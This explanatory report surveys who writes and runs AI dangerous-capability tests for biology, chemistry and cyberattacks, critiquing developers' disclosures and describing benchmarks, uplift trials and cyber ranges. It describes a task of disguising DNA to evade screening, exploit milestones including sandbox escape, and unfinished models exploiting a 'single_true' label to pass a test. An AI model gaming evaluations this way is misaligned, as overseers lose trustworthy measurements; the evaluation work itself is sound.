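SecureBio's rows differ from the others because it wrote the tests, ran them and published the results under its own name. It had access to versions of the model with different safeguard settings, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. It got access on October 26, delivered its final report to OpenAI four days before the model's release, and published its findings about two weeks after the release. It found mixed changes in capability from earlier models and no distinct jump. Its screening-evasion test mostly measures refusals, so it reflects safeguards more than ability.

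The developer assigns all of the ratings. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated the flagship of the time High for cybersecurity and biology and below High for self-improvement. OpenAI's decision to publish higher ratings for cybersecurity and self-improvement suggests that it was not looking only for reassuring results.

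### What three reports disclosed in spring 2025

Reed and colleagues made a much closer comparison of developers' reporting on hazards than any count of tests allows. They used STREAM, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. It covers six matters:

- why the test is relevant to a threat
- how its authors built and graded it
- how the developer elicited the model's abilities
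- how the model scored, and with what uncertainty
- how people or other models scored
- how the developer interpreted the result

All three researchers had helped write STREAM. They applied it to reports published before it existed, so no developer had a chance to follow it. Two of them scored most benchmarks separately, though only one did the initial scoring for Gemini. All three then settled the disagreements and invited each company's safety team to object. The reports they picked were among the most detailed available, which makes the gaps more significant.

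OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, a set of open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19. Combining the best example of each practice from all the reports would at least partly meet 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them in full. A developer could therefore have fixed many omissions by copying a competitor, often by adding one line with the number of questions or the experts' score.

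No developer met the other seven criteria. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Developers may have had legitimate reasons for some of these omissions, since a sample question about bioweapons could itself be hazardous and elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive parts of a sample question and letting an independent body confirm the elicitation in confidence.

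The researchers worked through three cases in which a missing detail changes how one reads the result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so a reader could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Once Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model was ahead of experts on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test the comparison flatters the model, because the experts had taken a harder version.)

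OpenAI's o3 report shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one right answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but anyone relying on the report would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virus work.

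In the Claude Opus 4 report, Anthropic gave results for 33 private questions on bioweapons knowledge, written by the consultancy Deloitte. It described their subject in general terms and gave no example, so readers can't tell whether a high score means the model recalled facts or planned a difficult procedure. Those abilities imply very different levels of danger.

The comparison leaves out uplift studies and red teaming, which STREAM didn't cover, and every risk outside chemistry and biology. It covers only three documents from one season, so it shouldn't be taken as a description of current practice.

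### What later reports changed

Some of the gaps have narrowed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card separates the biology tests used to judge High capability from those used to judge Critical capability, and lists purely informational tests under a separate heading, so readers can see which scores mattered to the decision. OpenAI's October 2026 list also includes a "multi-select" virology test, which, judging by its name, uses the harder format that SecureBio recommended.

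Recent cards also include sections on outside testing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 card has a section on UK AISI's testing. The developer still decides how much space these sections get.

Developers seem to have made little progress on the hardest criterion, which is saying what result would have led to a different decision. In November 2026, Mowshowitz complained that the company gave the result and the decision for Mythos 5.2 but left this out. Reed and colleagues made almost exactly the same complaint about the reports of spring 2025. Running more tests doesn't help much and may even make the problem worse, because a company has more freedom in how it weighs thirty mixed results than three.

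### How the companies compare

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long accounts of their hazard testing. They differ mainly in emphasis, as Anthropic relies heavily on human exercises for novel weapons, while OpenAI labels which tests are relevant to each threshold. Google DeepMind tested for similar dangers in 2025 but explained its benchmarks in much less detail.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compared a wider group of seven companies in the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The index has separate tables for the companies' dangerous-capability tests and for how they elicited those capabilities. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale harm such as bioterrorism, and only Anthropic had reported trials of biological risk with human participants.

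Meta and xAI were among the other four. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it described testing them for weapons and cyberattack risks but gave no scores. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published a short one the following month, with scores on several biology and cybersecurity benchmarks. Amazon, which the index left out, reported in 2025 that it had tested its Nova Premier model for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, using benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies. Practice may have changed with newer models.

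### Do the reports support the companies' claims?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticized these reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). His main point was that companies published results that often looked strong, then concluded that the model was safe enough without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. He also thought that companies put too little effort into elicitation and disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how much this understated a model's abilities.

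The STREAM comparison largely supports this for biology and chemistry, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the clearest example. A model can match or beat experts on six tests and still be of little use to a terrorist, perhaps because the hard part is lab work that written tests don't measure. But the developer has to make that argument, which takes more than a chart comparing the model's scores with those of other Gemini models.

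In some cases, developers can reasonably reply that they don't need to prove a model harmless if they apply the safeguards anyway. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with its expanded biological safeguards despite placing it below CB-2. In such cases, a weak capability test does limited damage, and it matters more whether the safeguards work.

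Developers can also fairly say that benchmarks are only part of the evidence, and the easiest part to publish. Red teaming and human exercises also inform the decision, and a rigid cutoff on one benchmark would be a poor way to make it. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have justifiable reasons to prefer an overall judgement while the science is this young.

The reply is much weaker when a company uses its tests to justify not applying stricter measures, as with CB-2. The safety case then depends on the model's failures, so readers need to know which results would have counted as success. Anthropic could announce before its next exercise that, say, feasibility scores of 6 out of 10 from two teams would make it treat the model as CB-2. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing such indicative conditions, which a company could revise as it learned more. This would take very little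 effort, and a company that later overrode its own conditions would have to explain why.

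## Who wrote the tests for biological and chemical hazards?

Outside groups wrote most of the well-known biology tests, and AI companies usually run them. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the tests that eight AI companies had reported for their leading models. Only four named their biology tests, and all four had used at least one from the nonprofit SecureBio.

### The public question sets

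The oldest of the main public tests is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that it cost over $200,000 to write. They came from 21 institutions, including the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio, MIT and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers. An early version of their paper describes 4,157 questions, but the released set has 3,668.

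Publishing a test of weapons knowledge risks spreading some of that knowledge, so the writers asked about topics close to the dangerous material, such as an earlier step in the same line of research. They also removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. With this design, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

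Google DeepMind ran the biology and chemistry questions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI ran them on Grok 4. xAI has a slight connection to the test because Jimmy Ba, one of the paper's more than fifty authors, listed xAI as his affiliation.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to laboratory work. Nine researchers, led by SecureBio's Jasper Götting and including staff from the Center for AI Safety, published it in April 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes an experiment, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The questions cover methods an attacker could misuse but leave out openly hazardous material.

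The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, although they could use any resource except AI and help from colleagues. In April 2026 SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, and in September OpenAI reported 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The strongest models have outscored every expert, but scores can still rise, so the test can still rank models.

SecureBio has written three similar sets. One covers a few pathogens that experts consider especially worrying, another covers routine molecular biology, and the third has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.5 scored between 53% and 65% on the three sets.

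Two VCT scores may refer to different sets of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model developed by Reflection, covers only the questions without images, as did xAI's report on Grok 4. It also puts the full test at 279 questions, while SecureBio and OpenAI put it at 322. Experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions, about the same as on the full test, but models may not score similarly on both.

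FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, designed LAB-Bench (2024) to measure how useful a model is to biologists, with no particular focus on danger. It has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a paper on a later benchmark, they cover the scientific literature, laboratory protocols, genetic sequences and figures. Developers have chosen the parts most relevant to their concerns. Google DeepMind, for example, used three, including ProtocolQA, in which the model must work out why an experiment failed.

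OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions so that models have to answer in their own words. It gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and set its threshold at 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, and this was the only one of OpenAI's four tests for the High level where it missed the threshold. OpenAI is best seen as a co-author of the test, because FutureHouse wrote the content but OpenAI decided how hard the test would be and what counted as a worrying score.

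FutureHouse researchers made a similar change themselves. *LABBench2* (2026) requires open-ended answers, often with files or sources that the model has to find, and models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original. The multiple-choice format had probably inflated their earlier scores considerably.

Igor Ivanov wrote BioLP-bench alone and published it in 2024. The model being tested reads a laboratory protocol containing one mistake that would ruin the experiment, along with several harmless changes, and has to find the mistake. A second model grades the answers. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 12.5% to 25.0% for four open-weight models. These were far from the strongest models, so their low scores don't show whether the test is still difficult for the leading ones. xAI has also used BioLP-bench, which suggests that a researcher working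 alone can still get a test into major developers' reports.

### Tests for agents

Unlike question sets, which measure what a model knows, newer tests measure whether it can do the work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets three tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments so that a DNA supplier's safety screening misses them, and programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Five of the six authors work at SecureBio and one at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and unnamed "collaborator organizations" paid for the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have used the tasks in their own testing.

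Experts spent 175 hours on the tasks and averaged 33%, 22% and 20%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94%, 78% and 100%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had to solve every task by writing code. A biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool. The evidence for the robot task is firmer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote scripts for a real robot, with a person passing on any error messages, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts.

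*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a competing test, criticizes ABC-Bench for having only one task, screening, that deals with a potential misuse. It instead has models design hazardous mutations, and concludes that leading models already have a substantial ability to do so.

SecureBio's second agent test, *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), follows one protein-design project from start to finish. Models use specialised biology software to alter a viral protein, in one planning task and eight practical steps. Eleven experts did three of the nine tasks. They matched or beat nearly all the models at running the design software but did worse than most at planning the project.

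Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to complete each practical step at least once in ten attempts. Its success rates were 30% on two steps, 50% on a third, and 60% on a fourth. Multiplying the rates for all eight steps gives it just under a 3% chance of completing the whole project without an error. This assumes success on one step doesn't affect the next. A user who could retry failed steps would do much better.

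Many of the strongest models refused tasks in both tests, which is good news about the safeguards but limits what the tests can measure. Seven of the 15 models in the protein study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every task, so an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, shared first place with Gemini 3 Pro. In ABC-Bench, GPT-5.4 and two recent Claude models refused every attempt at the screening task, even though it was worded to hide its purpose.

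### Private tests

Developers supplement these tests with private ones, often written with contractors. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. The threshold is 80%, the score experts would get if their most common answer to each question counted as their joint answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, or 90.0% if its refusals, equivalent to 16 of the 60 questions, count as correct. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and counted the model as above the threshold.

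For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write out 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions on each protocol, 156 in all, with each question describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. OpenAI tested 12 other experts and set its threshold at their 80th percentile score, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI thinks models may be becoming too capable for this test and the Gryphon set, and is considering retiring both.

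Anthropic has relied on contractors too. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it used long virology tasks it had developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, and computational-biology tasks from the company Faculty.

OpenAI's newer tests check whether a model has reached the Critical level, at which it could help an expert create a new kind of threat. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, developed one of them. Three others use unpublished laboratory results from the biotechnology company Velocity Bio and from academics. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on the thresholds for those three but admits that setting them is difficult. GPT-6 Astra fell short on all four tests, which was one reason OpenAI did not treat it as Critical for biology. That classification therefore depends partly on where the thresholds were set.

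UK AISI also keeps its question sets, Biology QA and Chemistry QA, private. In May 2024 it reported that several unnamed models had answered more than 600 private questions in the two subjects about as well as people with PhD-level training.

Some questions in such tests would help an attacker if they were published. Cai and colleagues withhold the name of the virus, the properties the model has to change and the scoring method, and Liu and colleagues leave out the prompt for the screening task. Publication would also let later models memorise the questions, or the laboratory results behind OpenAI's newer tests.

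Keeping a test private makes its mistakes harder to find. In one of OpenAI's older tests, a model had to pick out which of five protein designs would work, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred that only one would, because a label in the test software contained "single_true". OpenAI found the flaw by reading the models' transcripts and disclosed it when retiring the test. An outsider with access to the software might have found it sooner. Outsiders also can't run a developer's private test on a competitor's model, so a score on TroubleshootingBench is hard to compare with anything outside OpenAI.

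SecureBio avoids part of this problem by holding unpublished questions and running them itself on models from many companies, so the models can be compared without releasing the questions. Readers have to trust SecureBio's grading, but SecureBio has less reason than a developer to want a particular model to look safe.

Chemical weapons have received much less attention than biological ones. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only for biological risk, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind and xAI used WMDP's chemistry questions. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that by 2026 Anthropic had two specialists in chemical-weapons defence look for dangerous abilities in the model. OpenAI rates biology and chemistry as one category and uses its biology tests as the indicator for both, because it considers biological threats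 potentially more severe. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the tests OpenAI lists could miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry.

### Can people use what the models know?

The largest laboratory trial of this question ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

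Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

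Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show skills that are hard to describe, such as sterile technique.

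Active Site ran the trial, with funding from Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from six AI companies helped with design or operations. The funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, assessed samples without knowing who had used AI, and published their code. These precautions would have made it hard for a funder to change the result, but it would still have been better to keep the Forum's representative off the board.

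The main computer-based study found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI answered over 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper calls the AI group 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for the experts.

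Scale AI and SecureBio led this study, with researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. The paper's acknowledgements don't list a funder. Some of the biology novices had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than the average person. Even so, the models often scored higher alone than novices with AI did. On SecureBio's molecular-biology questions, for example, the best model scored 49% alone and novices with AI scored 25%.

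*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Both studies used much the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so stronger AI in one of them can't explain the gap. But those models all date from the first half of 2025, so the laboratory result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

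Developers also run their own trials. In Anthropic's virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, again a written exercise, the control group averaged 27% of the available marks, and the group using Mythos Preview as an agent had the highest average, 68%, according to *Section 2*. Participants using the model averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticises earlier uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples and missing control groups.

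### The same few groups

The table lists the tests that four developers reported in 2025, following the Future of Life Institute's comparison. The developers ran nearly all of these tests themselves.

| Developer and model | Tests written mainly by outside groups | Other biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | VCT; part of LAB-Bench; SecureBio's screening task and creative-biology test; Faculty's computational tasks | Long virology tasks, with three outside partners |
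| OpenAI, GPT-5 | VCT; ProtocolQA, rewritten by OpenAI | Gryphon questions; TroubleshootingBench; long-form questions on biological risk |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A single-answer SecureBio virology test; three parts of LAB-Bench; WMDP | Open-ended questions from specialists |
| xAI, Grok 4 | WMDP; BioLP-bench; text-only part of VCT | None named |

Nonprofits wrote most of the outside tests. University researchers contributed to WMDP but led none of these tests; their more prominent role was supplying questions and data. Developers usually run the tests, but the main exception is SecureBio, which ran four of its own question sets on GPT-5.

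Several people also worked on more than one of these projects. Nathaniel Li was the first author of WMDP and a co-author of both VCT and the computer-based uplift study. Alex Kleinman of Active Site helped lead the laboratory trial and co-wrote ABC-Bench. Two of VCT's authors were on the three-person committee that decided which trial participants had attended enough sessions. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, helped write the STREAM reporting checklist. Sentinel Bio funded both ABC-Bench and the trial.

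The main risk of this overlap is that everyone shares a mistaken assumption. OpenAI hypothesizes that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles to making a known biological weapon, and VCT, ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench and TroubleshootingBench all test troubleshooting of laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, growing cells was easier for novices than the researchers had expected, even though it depends on this kind of skill. Assembling DNA was harder than expected, partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. If the hypothesis is partly wrong, more tests from the same groups won't reveal it.

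Developers may also write a larger share of the most important tests in future. The public question sets mostly cover known threats, and the strongest models now outscore experts on many of these sets. The difficult decisions concern new weapons, and the tests for those rely on private data and exercises that the developers arrange. When Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below its threshold for new weapons, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed with the equivalent decision for that model, but thought the same level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models. They urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups and to have independent bodies assess the risk.

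## Who wrote the tests for cyberattack skills?

Universities wrote most of the well-known public tests of cyberattack skill, while nonprofits wrote most of those in biology. Cyberattack tests are easier to write than biology tests because a program can check whether an attack worked, so specialists don't have to grade every answer. Test writers can also build tasks from real flaws that the software's makers have already fixed, so publishing a task gives attackers little new help against up-to-date systems.

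Universities play a smaller role in tests that simulate an attack on a whole network. UK AISI and private contractors built the main ones, and they keep many of the details confidential.

### Puzzles, exploits and networks

A task set is a collection of short, separate puzzles, usually capture-the-flag challenges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on why the institute moved beyond task sets, lists their strengths and weaknesses. They are easy to grade, and public competitions supply a human comparison, such as how long the first team took. But players post solutions online. The puzzles also tend to involve a few Linux machines that can all connect to each other, with few false leads and nobody watching for intruders. A high score shows that a model has particular skills, but not that it could combine them in a real attack.

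In an exploit benchmark, the model gets a known flaw in real software and has to turn it into a working attack, called an exploit. Crashing a program is often fairly easy, but taking control of a well-defended one requires specialist skill. The test measures how far a model can get with one flaw, but not whether it could have found the flaw itself or known what to do after breaking in.

A cyber range tests that wider ability, since the model has to use what it finds on one machine to get into another and keep to a plan for hours. The individual flaws may be easier to exploit than those in an exploit benchmark. When a model gets stuck, it can be hard to tell whether it lacked a technical skill or lost track of the plan.

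### The university tests

Stanford researchers led two of the tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 challenges from four capture-the-flag competitions. BountyBench uses flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers a reward, or bounty. According to the Stanford AI Lab, models have to find, exploit or repair these flaws, and the test covers 25 systems and 40 bounties worth between $10 and $30,485. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) calls adding bounties "highly labor-intensive", because the team had to set up each system, recreate the flaw from a written report, and write a working exploit and sometimes a repair.

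Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois led the development of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of 40 critical flaws in web applications. In the *CVE-Bench* paper, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) credit the US AI Safety Institute with contributing to the benchmark. It also runs on Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, so the US and UK governments each had a small part in it.

CyberGym, from Berkeley, is much larger, with 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects. A model passes a task if it produces an input that crashes the faulty program. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that the best model passed about 20% of the tasks when CyberGym came out in 2025.

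| Test | Main authors | Size | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Stanford | 40 challenges | Finding a hidden string |
| BountyBench | Stanford | 40 bounties | Finding, exploiting or repairing a flaw |
| CVE-Bench | University of Illinois | 40 flaws | Causing one of eight kinds of damage |
| CyberGym | Berkeley | 1,507 flaws | Triggering the flaw |
| ExploitGym | Four universities and institutes, with company co-authors | 898 flaws | Running unauthorised code through the intended flaw |
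| ExploitBench | Carnegie Mellon and Bugcrowd | 41 flaws | Up to 16 milestones per flaw |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Private | Carrying out attacks of several stages |
| The Last Ones | UK AISI, very likely with SpecterOps | One network | Up to 32 steps |

AI companies have written tests too. Meta's CyberSecEval, first released in 2023, tests whether models write insecure code and whether they help with attacks. Lee and Brumley cite a later experiment in which attack software from CyberSecEval's third version, running on leading models of 2025, could not complete an attack across several machines. Anthropic helped produce SCONE-bench through its fellowship programme and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The benchmark uses 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) and scores models by how much simulated money they steal.

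Universities and companies worked closely together on ExploitGym, Berkeley's follow-up to CyberGym. Seven of its 16 authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) write that the academics designed the benchmark and method, while the companies gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped run some experiments. The researchers needed that access to test models without their safeguards. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit.

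With standard software defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on the most tasks, 157 of 898, while GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120. When the researchers reran the successful tasks with defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself, and only an AI judge from Anthropic checked whether each exploit had used the intended flaw. This complicates the comparison with other models, because for most of them an OpenAI judge also checked, and people settled disagreements. When checked against human reviewers, the Anthropic judge made two mistakes in 58 cases, both times giving credit for an exploit of the wrong flaw. That error rate is too low to explain a lead of 37.

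The difference in instructions is harder to discount. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic staff, states that every model received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues record that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. The file may have made little difference, but nobody tested the model without it.

### How ExploitBench scores a model

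ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty software and the fix, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 milestones, or flags, in five tiers.

| Tier | Flags | What the model has shown it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Reach the faulty code |
| 4 | 3 | Trigger the flaw, often with a crash |
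| 3 | 4 | Manipulate memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain the damage |
| 2 | 5 | Get information or manipulate memory outside the sandbox |
| 1 | 2 | Redirect the program and run code of its choice |

A program awards the flags. For the lower tiers, it checks which code ran and compares the faulty version of V8 with the repaired one. For the higher tiers, the exploit must pass three rounds of a challenge, such as retrieving a secret number, with new random values each round. This catches many shortcuts. In the main runs, 429 submissions relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit that way.

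Flags also show progress that a pass-or-fail test would miss, but an average over them needs careful reading. The public leaderboard reports the average share of flags a model earns, as Epoch AI, a research group, explains. A model that completed the three lowest tiers on every flaw would have nine of the 16 flags, or 56%, without a single full exploit. In tests by the UK and US government institutes in July 2026, leading US models averaged 76% but ran code of their choice on only 20 of the 41 flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. (Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 32% and had no full exploits.)

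Scores also depend on how the runner sets up the test. Lee and Brumley added prompts that urged a model to continue or submit its work. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 reached the third tier on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Such differences make it difficult to choose a single set-up that is fair to every model.

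### Who made and paid for ExploitBench

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley both work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley is also chief AI and science officer at Bugcrowd, a security company. UK AISI and CAISI describe the test as Carnegie Mellon's, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) describes it as Bugcrowd's, launched in collaboration with the university. It seems fairest to credit both organizations.

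Bugcrowd has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI companies training environments that teach models to find, exploit and repair flaws. Brumley's announcement of ExploitBench on the Bugcrowd site advertises these environments. He also writes there that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox on about half of the flaws, but in the paper's main runs it did so on two of 41. In the other set-ups, GPT-5.5 built tools inside the sandbox on about half of the flaws, so Brumley may have confused the two tiers.

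The only funding the paper names is credit from Anthropic for using its models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also gave credits. At the average costs in the paper, running Mythos Preview three times on every flaw, with and without the extra prompts, would cost about $62,000, a large bill for a university team.

Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic "had no involvement in the measurements themselves". But Cheng and colleagues say Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The Claude scores are therefore Anthropic's own results on an outside test.

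Automatic grading makes this less of a problem than it would be in biology, because a developer can't easily get a program to award a flag that wasn't earned. But Lee and Brumley published transcripts only for the publicly available models, so other researchers can't do the same checks on their most striking result, that Mythos Preview achieved full exploits on 18 flaws in the main runs.

### The 32 steps of "The Last Ones"

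UK AISI's best-known range simulates an attack on a company. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The network has four sections and about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones.

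UK AISI usually runs each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of complete attacks. Models with similar averages can complete very different numbers of attacks. A model that finished six attacks and stopped at step 23 in the other four would average 28.4 steps. Another that stopped at step 28 or 29 every time would have about the same average but would never complete the attack and get the data.

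The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its cyber range, unlike a real network, has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a deliberate path to the goal. A complete attack is therefore good evidence that a model could break through a small, poorly defended network once inside, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same at a company with a competent security team.

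UK AISI had help from SpecterOps, a security company. The company's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, quotes the institute thanking it for "designing and building the cyber ranges" behind the institute's research on multi-step attacks. The quotation doesn't name the ranges, but UK AISI had only two around that time, so SpecterOps very likely helped build "The Last Ones". SpecterOps also sells ranges to AI companies.

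Ghanem argues, plausibly, that so few suitable ranges existed because the people who can build a realistic company network are busy defending real ones, and because most existing ranges were for training people or testing older kinds of AI. Running a range costs far less than building one. UK AISI puts a full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so the difficulty for a university would mostly be building the network.

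### Irregular's private scenarios

Irregular is the main contractor writing cyber tests for AI developers. Its staff study real attacks, work out the decisions the attackers faced, and build new environments that require similar decisions. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes simulated employees who respond to attempts to trick them, and monitoring tools that react to the model's actions. It therefore tests some things that "The Last Ones" leaves out.

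Irregular keeps the scenarios private, mainly so that models can't learn them in training. As with the private biology tests, outsiders can't check the tasks or run them on other models.

The company also rates how hard its tests are. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, leading developers have used its SOLVE scale for 18 months. SOLVE+ extends the scale to whole attacks. An author first rates each step on five skills, such as reconnaissance and staying hidden. The ratings are then combined as ln(e^a + e^b + e^c + e^d + e^f − 4), where a, b, c, d and f are the five ratings. Two skills rated 3.0 and three rated zero give 3.7 rather than 6, so the result depends mostly on the hardest skill. The same formula combines the steps, and a sixth skill, planning, can add up to two points to the total.

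Irregular admits that the scale is subjective, and has colleagues review the ratings before it uses a test. It also published a worked example based on a known espionage group's methods, which scored 5.4, or medium difficulty. Outsiders can dispute that rating, but not the ratings Irregular gives to the private scenarios it writes.

### What current system cards use

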